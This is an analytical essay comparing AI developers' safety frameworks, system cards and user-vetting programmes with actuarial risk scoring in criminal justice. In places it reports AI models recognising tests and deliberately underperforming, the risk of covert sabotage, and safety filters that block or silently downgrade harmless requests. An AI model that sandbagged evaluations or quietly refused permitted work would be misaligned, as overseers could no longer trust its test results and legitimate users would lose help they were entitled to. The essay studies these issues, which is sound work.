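
### Remaining risk and the decision

Google calls the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk". When a model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny for why the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse, they consider how well the safeguards resist attack and how often people have attempted similar misuse. They may also consider whether other companies' models already offer the same help.

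The number of people with access matters too. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published afterwards, sets out threats, test results and conclusions for each type of danger. Its weapons section also considers whether the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

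Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model available to the public on a given date, along with any internal models that the company thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to state how much risk remains from each threat and whether the benefits justify it. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

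Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about sabotage on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) is low. It then gives reasons why the case might be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a short review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A reader can dispute a particular claim more easily in a document like this than in a single overall rating.

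At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release or development that depends on it may proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

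External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic sometimes seeks outside review without being obliged to, as it did with METR's reviews of the August report, but the terms can be restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

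Google's framework covers governance in one paragraph and leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it never identifies. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little external accountability. Google also treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable and does not require an assessment of residual risk. The earlier judgement about the threshold therefore determines whether most later steps happen.

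OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

### One model from test to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows the process applied to a single model. Developers publish a system card when they release a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos permits more of them and is available directly only to vetted people and organisations.

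Anthropic tested Mythos for the dangers named in its policy and judged that the model had crossed CB-1, because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Fable therefore kept the biological safeguards of its predecessor, Fable 5. At CB-2, Anthropic promises mainly to extend existing protections to more uses, so a mistake about that threshold would have changed its own obligations less than one might expect. The mistake would matter more if Anthropic had to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

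Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The model remained well below the company's human researchers, and METR's tests were consistent with that. For catastrophe caused by misalignment, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The two ratings are easy to confuse, and in June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card that said "low" where the body said "very low".

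Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, but the model was better at it than any of the company's earlier models, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block some harmless requests. These blocked requests are false positives, like the 34 men in the Illinois example, although the immediate harm here is a refused answer rather than a longer stay in prison. The company reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and no critical way around the filters. It then released both versions.

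### How good are the written commitments?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8 percent to about a third of the available marks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored a little over half. The remaining marks were for things that no company had fully put in writing. The scores also depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, so the gaps between companies are probably more informative than the absolute percentages.

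SaferAI scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its own framework, or score poorly despite taking precautions it never published. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report that it had left its biological weapons filters off for eleven months of exchanges between contractors and its models. The public learned this from the disclosure and could not have learned it by reading the policy, which is an argument for requiring regular reports as well as good frameworks.

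Some of the scores apply to policies that have since changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies' policies from before the latest changes, with Anthropic at version 2.2 and Google at 3.0. Anthropic replaced its policy completely in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. It added Risk Reports and Roadmaps but dropped its unconditional promise on safeguards, so a new assessment could score it higher or lower. Google's April update strengthened its recommended security and added the tracked levels, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement overall. OpenAI's framework is still the April 2025 version.

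## Whether AI developers have the statistics that actuarial methods need

An actuarial method needs a fixed rule and past outcomes to derive it from. AI developers lack the rule but could write one quickly. The outcomes are harder to get, because someone must have recorded many similar cases and how each turned out.

### Building a penal instrument

American federal prisons score every prisoner with a tool called PATTERN, which the government developed to comply with a 2018 statute. Like Burgess, its developers used the records of people who had already left prison. They looked at who had reoffended within three years. Burgess gave every characteristic one point, but PATTERN gives them different weights, and age counts heavily. The other characteristics include criminal history, past violence, breaches of prison rules and courses completed. A prisoner's total puts him in one of four risk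 bands.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The table gives the results for the 35,136 men. "Reoffended" means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

| Band | Points | Share of the men | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
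| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 23.6% | 77.5% |

A score of 60 means only that a man belongs to a group in which about three-quarters reoffended. If one man is picked at random from those who reoffended and another from those who did not, the first will have the higher score about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Eligible prisoners in the lower two bands can earn up to 15 days of credit towards release for every 30 days of courses, while the others can earn only 10.

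The statute requires a new check every year. In the first one, reviewers found mistakes in how the tool's developers had coded and scored the items, and the government rebuilt the tool. The reviewers could find those mistakes because they had the data and could redo the calculations.

The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use to decide whom to release before trial, works in the same way with nine facts. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from a project that helps courts use the tool, the PSA converts the totals for missing court and for a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports that researchers developed the tool from about 750,000 cases and tested it on another 500,000 from a different mix of places. RAND's scale for robbers had lacked this test on separate cases.

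### When the outcome is rare

When an outcome is rare, most of the people a tool flags can be false positives, even if the tool was built on a large sample and carefully checked. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 200 of them will reoffend. A tool flags 70 percent of those who will reoffend (its sensitivity) and clears 70 percent of those who won't (its specificity). It therefore flags 140 of the 200 and 240 of the other 800. Of the 380 people flagged, 37 percent reoffend.

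Now suppose only 20 of the 1,000 will reoffend. The same tool flags 14 of them along with 294 harmless people, so only 4.5 percent of the 308 people it flags reoffend. The tool is as good as before, and only the base rate has changed. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of flagged people who reoffend is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

To reach 37 percent again at the lower base rate, the tool would have to clear about 97.6 percent of harmless people instead of 70 percent.

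PATTERN was right less often about the people it flagged when the outcome was rarer. Among men, 46.8 percent reoffended in some way, as did about 68 percent of those the tool put in the upper two bands. For violent reoffending by women, the base rate was 5.5 percent, and the tool was right for about 18 percent of the women it flagged. (The cut-offs also differ, so the base rate is not the whole explanation.) It flagged 389 of the 5,157 women. Within three years, police arrested about 70 of them for a violent offence, along with about 215 women the tool had not flagged. Predicting that no woman would be arrested for a violent offence would have produced about 285 mistakes, while the tool made more than 500. The tool was still informative, since flagged women were about four times as likely as the others to be arrested for a violent offence, but an official who treated every flagged woman as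 violent would have been wrong about most of them.

### Does a formula beat an expert?

The case for actuarial methods is that formulas predict better than human judges. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that had compared the two. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and human judges did so in only 6 to 16 percent. The judges' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. In many studies, though, the two did about equally well, so the evidence supports a reliable but modest advantage for formulas.

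Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, seemed to contradict this. They found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They showed each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A simple formula that used two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. Dartmouth, the researchers' university, identifies the two facts as age and number of previous convictions in its announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

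The second finding is a criticism of COMPAS, but it hardly counts against actuarial methods, since a formula that uses two facts is as actuarial as one that uses 137. The first finding depended on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues pointed out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that the volunteers saw only a few relevant facts, learned after every answer whether they had been right, and were judging a group in which almost half reoffended. Judges seldom have any of these advantages.

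When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got almost the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then tested predictions of violent offences, where the base rate was 11 percent. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people who received feedback 83 percent, and people who received none only 60 percent. The researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate, but they still predicted far too much violence.

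Predicting that nobody will be violent is about as accurate as COMPAS's 89 percent, so it is more useful to compare how well each method ranks people by risk. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions of probationers, 9 percent of whom went back to prison, and no feedback. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back, compared with an expected 50 percent for a random half. The riskiest half included 74 percent when ranked by an existing risk questionnaire and 80 percent when ranked by the researchers' own formula. The extra information improved the formula's rankings but did little to improve the participants' rankings.

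An AI developer judging whether its model might contribute to a catastrophe faces the conditions that were hardest for Lin's participants: a rare outcome, a great deal of information, and feedback that may never come. Developers may not exaggerate the danger as the participants did, because they have a product to sell and the participants did not. But the research is still a reason to distrust unaided judgement in these conditions. In criminal justice, the remedy is a formula fitted to past outcomes.

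### No run of past catastrophes

Burgess had 285 parole violators to learn from, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that no historical data exist for AI misuse or for models that act against their developers' intentions.

A clean record is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers had released 50 highly capable models and none had led to a catastrophe. If every release had carried a 6 percent chance of one, a clean record would still occur almost one time in twenty. The record therefore gives good grounds for rejecting only risks above about 6 percent per release, a limit too high to be reassuring. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean releases. The calculation also assumes that the models are alike. The Illinois parole table of 1938 was overstating the danger within two years, even though prisoners change much more slowly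 than AI models do.

Developers therefore use capability tests, threat models and expert argument. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how harm might come about, and developers use it in place of the outcome counts used in Illinois. Burgess could connect the label "gangster" with parole violations because he had records of the violations. An AI company connects a high score on a virology test with a biological attack by arguing that the attacker would otherwise lack that knowledge. The argument may well be right, but there is no outcome data to check it against.

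Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some do use numbers. Among the 2025 versions, those of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, set thresholds as scores on public tests of dangerous abilities. Nvidia's rated models from MR1 to MR5, much like the six-point scale of the Public Safety Assessment. But while a court can find out how often people with a score of 4 miss their hearings, there are no such records of how often MR4 models cause a disaster.

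Tests also miss risks, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) discover nothing, particularly if they had little time or access. Models are also increasingly able to detect tests and behave differently during them.

Some of the frequencies that actuarial methods need are available. A company that screens millions of conversations can sample them and estimate how many harmless requests its filters block. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so there are records of how often they succeed and how much the attacks cost. Developers lack the statistics to get from these measurements to the probability of a catastrophe.

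### Estimating the risk from its parts

Nuclear engineers also had too few meltdowns to calculate the risk from past accidents, so they broke an accident into steps and estimated the probability of each. If a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 demands, its backup once in 100, and the operators fail to step in once in 10, all three fail together about once in a million demands. This holds only if the failures are independent. If a flood could disable both pumps, the estimate would be too low. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, also proposed a limit to compare the results with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his upper bound for nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to match the risks of ordinary life.

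*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to AI. It sets out attack scenarios and estimates the harm in each without AI. It then estimates how the harm changes when attackers use AI, treating a model's scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of how much the model helps them. Some of the estimates come from human experts and others from language models. The paper combines them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link.

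An invented example shows the uses and limits of such a model. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If experts think AI will raise the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 8 percent, the expected damage rises to $192 million. More of that increase comes from the higher success rate than from the extra attempts, so a developer can see where safeguards would help most. But if the experts consider any success rate between 5 and 15 percent plausible, the expected damage could be anywhere from $120 million to $360 million. That threefold range comes from uncertainty about one step, and a realistic scenario has many uncertain steps.

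Cybercrime is also the easy case because it has a baseline. For a biological attack that kills thousands, experts have to supply nearly all the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends eliciting these estimates formally and warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure. It also recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's belief and revise it as evidence comes in.

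For example, an expert might think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a weapon. The model then passes a test that 80 percent of such dangerous models would pass, but only 20 percent of others. Bayes' rule raises the expert's estimate from 10 percent to 31 percent. A colleague who started at 1 percent ends up at 4 percent, and one who started at 50 percent ends up at 80 percent. All three have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they still disagree widely. In Illinois they could have settled the disagreement by counting. With AI, even the 80 and 20 percent figures are guesses, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous on which to try the test.

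Some critics want AI developers to estimate probabilities anyway. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in versions from December 2023 to March 2025 and complained that none provided for estimating probabilities. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. They want companies to estimate their chances of failing to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability, and then the risk that remains. They answer the objection that people would dispute these estimates by saying that such dispute is largely the purpose of making them.

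The complaint still applies to later documents. When Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September 2026, readers could not tell whether that meant a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Publishing a numerical guess would at least show the size of the change. People might read the guess the way they read PATTERN's percentages, which come from tens of thousands of cases, but a company can make this less likely by giving a range and saying who guessed it.

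### Uncertainty and precaution

The criminologist Pat O'Malley's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps describe what the frameworks do instead. *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004) reserves "risk" for governing the future through statistical probability and uses "uncertainty" for governing it through experience, foresight and judgement. O'Malley treats uncertainty as a method in its own right, not as a failed attempt at statistical prediction, though most practices combine the two. Entrepreneurs routinely decide under uncertainty, and courts do not use statistical frequencies when they ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

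François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, describes another possibility, precaution, in a 2002 essay in a book that Jonathan Simon co-edited. Insurance works when losses are frequent enough to count and money can make up for them. Precaution is for harms that may be grave and irreversible when science can't yet establish how likely they are. Decision-makers then have to take mere suspicions of harm seriously.

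In these terms, the frameworks govern mainly through uncertainty, with precaution at certain points. OpenAI acted on a suspicion when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. Google's framework is much less precautionary for a model that reaches none of its thresholds, because Google then accepts the remaining risk without assessing it. All three companies describe these decisions in the language of risk, using levels, thresholds and ratings.

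### Which objection transfers

Objections to statistical sorting mostly don't apply to AI developers. Buruma (2004), in *Risk Assessment and Criminal Law*, asks whether a court may draw conclusions about one person from predictions about a group, even when those predictions are sound. AI developers instead examine a single model, in far more detail than the Illinois supervisor of paroles examined each man. Meehl would call this clinical prediction, the individual study that the new penology was supposed to have displaced. Grove's findings suggest that developers might predict better with a formula, but they have no outcomes to fit one to.

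A different objection does apply, which is that the vocabulary of risk management may suggest a precision the frameworks lack. Khlaaf and Myers West, who are mainly concerned with military uses, argue that AI developers have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and changed their meaning. An engineer's safety case has to show that a system meets a limit society has already accepted, and no such limit exists for AI. The risk labels also differ in whether they can be checked. "Low" is an odd name for a PATTERN band in which 31 percent reoffended, but anyone can look up that figure and dispute the name, whereas a "low" risk of catastrophe has no such figure behind it.

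It is unclear how much this misleads people. Anthropic and Google both admit in their documents that their assessments are partly subjective, which warns careful readers but not a legislator or journalist who sees only the rating.

Developers can reasonably reply that structured judgement is still better than unstructured judgement. Lin and colleagues note that structured human judgement has consistently been better at predicting violence and other reoffending. Dressel and Farid's experiment can support the same point, since amateurs given a few relevant facts and quick feedback nearly matched a commercial tool. A framework likewise makes staff ask the same questions about every model. It also lets outsiders disagree with a particular step, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

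The reply is a convincing defence of having frameworks, but a less convincing defence of their contents. Dressel and Farid's volunteers saw the right facts because decades of outcomes had shown which facts mattered. A framework's questions come from threat models, and if those models omit a danger, the assessment will consistently miss it, however well organised it is.

Feedback is the easier half to supply. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' estimates of risk and show them later what happened. AI companies could do the same for events that do occur, such as outsiders defeating a new filter within a month. They could score each estimate with the rule Lin's team used to pay participants, 1 − (*Y* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 90 percent scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if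 it doesn't, while an estimate of 50 percent scores 0.75 either way. A bad record on filters would be a strong reason to doubt that the same people can judge the chance of a catastrophe, though a good record would not prove that they can.

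## Which models, companies and people the frameworks classify

When the Illinois parole board classed a man as a bad risk, he stayed in prison. Anthropic, by contrast, was classifying something it had built and wanted to sell when it decided that Fable 5.1 had crossed the company's lower threshold for weapons. Nobody owes a model the individual consideration that a prisoner can claim, and a mistaken classification harms different people in the two cases.

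| | Risk scores in criminal justice | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | State officials | The company that built the model |
| Who or what they classify | Defendants and prisoners, most of whom have little power | The company's own product |
| Who bears a false positive | The person held, who loses liberty | The company, which loses sales, and its users, who lose a tool |
| Who bears a false negative | Victims of the new crime | Mostly people outside the company |
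| Which error tempts the classifier | False positives | False negatives |

A parole board has good reason to err towards severity, because it gets the blame when a man it released kills someone, but nobody can count the men it keeps in prison who would have done no harm.

An AI company has the opposite incentive. Suppose it can release a model now or lose $500 million in sales by spending three months on safeguards that would remove a particular danger. Releasing now carries a 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion through compensation and lost business. The expected damage is $1 billion, more than the lost sales, so it is worth waiting. But the company's share of that expected damage is only $50 million, so on purely commercial grounds it should release the model now.

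Companies sometimes act on a classification that may be a false positive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its own work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, but could not rule it out.

The criminological objection loses much of its basis here because the power is reversed. Feeley and Simon described officials sorting an underclass that had no say in the categories. Anthropic chooses its own thresholds and runs its own tests, and it was worth $965 billion in June, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Even the laws that classify developers by size single out the largest. Critics of parole scores usually fear that officials are too severe with people who can't resist them, but with the frameworks there is more reason to fear that companies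 are too lenient with themselves.

### How companies sort their users

A company that classes its model as dangerous can still sell it if it controls who uses the model and for what. These controls can shift the burden of caution from the company to some of its customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that many would be harmless. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while staff built a more precise filter, which would have lost Anthropic sales and kept everyone waiting. The broad filter let Anthropic sell the model at once, but most of the burden fell on people who work in biology.

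Most people never apply for special access. They use Fable, whose filters check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. When a filter flags something, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line usually answers instead. At this level Anthropic sorts requests, so a virology professor and someone who intends harm get the same treatment if they type the same question.

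Anthropic sorts people when they ask for more. Anthropic described its plan for this in October 2024, when it said it would judge prospective partners on "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels of access for security work:

- Defense Access covers jobs such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply, but they must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
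- Red Team Access is for people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, and only organisations can apply. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with professional certificates, and supply evidence of recent work.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications in collaboration with the US government and normally allows an organisation no more than 25 users.

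OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for its lower tier, Blue, but Blue access does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the company's newest models. Only organisations can apply for the higher tier, Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals seeking trusted access must pass a government ID check. Since September they have also had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, or return to ordinary access. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which tests usefulness and has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous.

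Biologists have had fewer ways to get access. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models while it and the US government prepared an access programme. In September the trade publication R&D World described that programme as open by invitation to selected American organisations. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though access still goes to vetted organisations.

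OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is also open only to organisations, whose proposed research must fit their institutional mission. OpenAI asks applicants about their controls on insiders, including a named person who watches for threats from staff, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. This is a small case of responsibilization, since OpenAI passes part of the work of policing individual researchers to their employers.

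None of this vetting is strictly actuarial. Neither company has published a rule that gives applicants points for a certificate, or evidence that people with certificates misuse models less often. The vetting is closer to licensing someone to handle explosives. But it still judges people partly by the groups they belong to. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access, so a gifted researcher who works alone can't get it however good her record, much as a careful 22-year-old has to pay the young driver's premium.

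Admission also brings closer monitoring. Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Parole officials give the most supervision to the people they trust least, whereas Anthropic closely monitors some of its most trusted customers because they have the most dangerous tools.

### Location and nationality

Some exclusions leave no room for individual judgement. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a person can be banned for repeatedly violating the usage policy, but also for opening an account from an unsupported location, even if they have done nothing dangerous.

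The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

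If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a Norwegian doctor living in Chicago would have lost access while her American colleagues kept it, regardless of her conduct. This is the closest match to the criminological complaint, and the state defined the group. Such a restriction may also lead companies to collect more information about all their users. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

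### How many people the companies wrongly block

Anthropic has published some figures on how often its filters act, but they don't give an error rate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average at launch. Outside testers' results depended on what they asked. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable handed over to Opus on roughly 8 percent of tasks in a general test. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

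These numbers are compatible. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology or security, and the filters stop all of them, along with 1 percent of the other 970. The filters would then act in only about 40 sessions, or 4 percent, even though a biologist couldn't use the model for work.

In August Anthropic reported that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. R&D World pointed out that this is a relative reduction, and that Anthropic had published neither an absolute false-positive rate nor the mix of test questions. If the old filter wrongly stopped 90 percent of harmless biology questions, the new one would stop 13.5 percent; if the old one stopped 20 percent, the new one would stop 3 percent.

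Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". But Anthropic does intend to block much of professional virology and drug design, because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. A harmless vaccine researcher who gets a weaker model is therefore not counted as a false positive, even though the system has treated her as a possible danger. Under a similar definition, the Illinois board would have counted a mistake only when a clerk added up a man's points incorrectly.

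The base-rate problem applies here too. Very few people who ask about viruses are planning an attack, so most of the questions that even an excellent filter blocked would be harmless. That may well be acceptable, but a blocked question is therefore almost no evidence of bad intent.

A ban applies to the whole account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show the error rate for bans related to biology or cybersecurity.

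The appeal figures don't give an overall error rate. The number of appeals was only about 3.5 percent of the number of bans, and roughly one appeal in nine or ten succeeded. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably much too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But the 42,000 successful appeals probably undercount the mistakes, because some people with a good case would have given up or gone to a competitor.

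### Notice, reasons and appeal

For a day after Fable 5's launch, some users had no way of knowing that Anthropic had classified their requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the model silently downgraded certain requests about developing advanced AI, a practice Anthropic had disclosed deep in a 319-page system card. After researchers complained, the company apologised and promised to show a notice every time and to give customers who connect their own software to the model a reason for each refusal. The complaint succeeded because researchers had found the disclosure and objected in public, a remedy most users don't have.

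According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users currently see a notice when the model has changed, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. They can edit the request, try again or send feedback. However, something the user never typed, such as a passage in a web page, may have triggered the filter. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those that its biology filter stops before the model has produced any output. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but the charges also fall on innocent users.

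People whom Anthropic bans can appeal through a form that its own safeguards team reviews. Rejected applicants for security access have a less formal remedy. In July, Anthropic admitted in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reports and appeals. Under the current instructions, unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw accepted applicants' access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms for biology go further and allow it to suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business.

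Defendants have far more protection when US federal prosecutors seek to detain them before trial as dangerous. They get a hearing before a judge, with a lawyer, and can testify, call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses. To detain them, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep others safe, and must give written reasons. A higher court can overturn the decision on appeal.

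Defendants have less protection against the score itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the company that sold the tool kept its formula secret. But the court required written warnings about the tool's limits and held that the score could not determine the sentence. A user who appeals a ban has no comparable outsider to set limits, because the company that wrote and applied the rule also decides the appeal.

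### How much protection users need

The difference in what people stand to lose mostly justifies the difference in protection. A man who wrongly spends two more years in prison loses far more than a student whose question about toxins goes to Opus. The student usually gets a useful answer a few seconds later and can also use another company's model, so a hearing before a judge for every filter mistake would be excessive.

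Sorting also lets companies give access to legitimate experts. A company that could not distinguish between users would have to give a hospital's security team and an extortionist the same access, so it would either withhold useful help from the hospital or provide dangerous help to the extortionist. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", and the programme exists partly to reduce that friction. Burgess's idea of releasing bad risks under closer supervision rested on similar reasoning.

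This is a good defence of having tiers, but it doesn't justify every way of assigning people to them. Established organisations can easily produce certificates, accreditations and a named security officer, while independent researchers and people at new firms often can't, though they may be just as trustworthy. If they are rejected, they could lose work if their clients come to expect the newest models. Going to a competitor may not help much, since OpenAI also keeps its higher security tier for organisations. Companies should therefore give fuller reasons for bans and failed applications than for a single blocked request, and let someone outside the original team review those decisions.

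Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, so an independent review of every ban would be impractical. It could instead ask outsiders to re-examine 1,000 bans chosen at random, including some that were never appealed. If they found that 10 percent were mistaken, the true share would very probably be between 8 and 12 percent.

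## How assessment changes the behaviour of those assessed

The men Burgess scored could do little to change their scores, because their fathers' nationalities and their own past offences were already on file when a clerk counted the points. But people who know whom officials are watching can often change what they do, and officials who act on a prediction also change the records they will use for the next one. Bernard Harcourt made an argument about each effect in *Against Prediction* (2007), which opposes the use of prediction in policing and punishment.

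### When targeting raises crime

Harcourt was answering economists who defended profiling as efficient. In their leading model (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001), police search whichever group of drivers carries drugs more often. Those drivers respond by carrying drugs less, and police keep moving searches towards them until searches of every group succeed equally often. Barnes points out in *Against Judgment* (2008) that police in this model try to maximise the share of searches that find something, which is not the same as minimising crime. Each extra search of one group also means one fewer search of another, whose members may then offend more.

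An invented example shows how this could increase crime. Group A has 200 people who together commit 20 offences a year, and group B has 800 people who together commit 40. Police make 100 stops a year, 20 in A and 80 in B. Because people in A offend at twice the rate, police move ten stops from B to A. That raises stops in A by 50 percent and cuts stops in B by 12.5 percent.

| | Offences in A | Offences in B | Total |
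|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After, if both groups are equally responsive | 16 | 42 | 58 |
| After, if A is a quarter as responsive as B | 18 | 44 | 62 |

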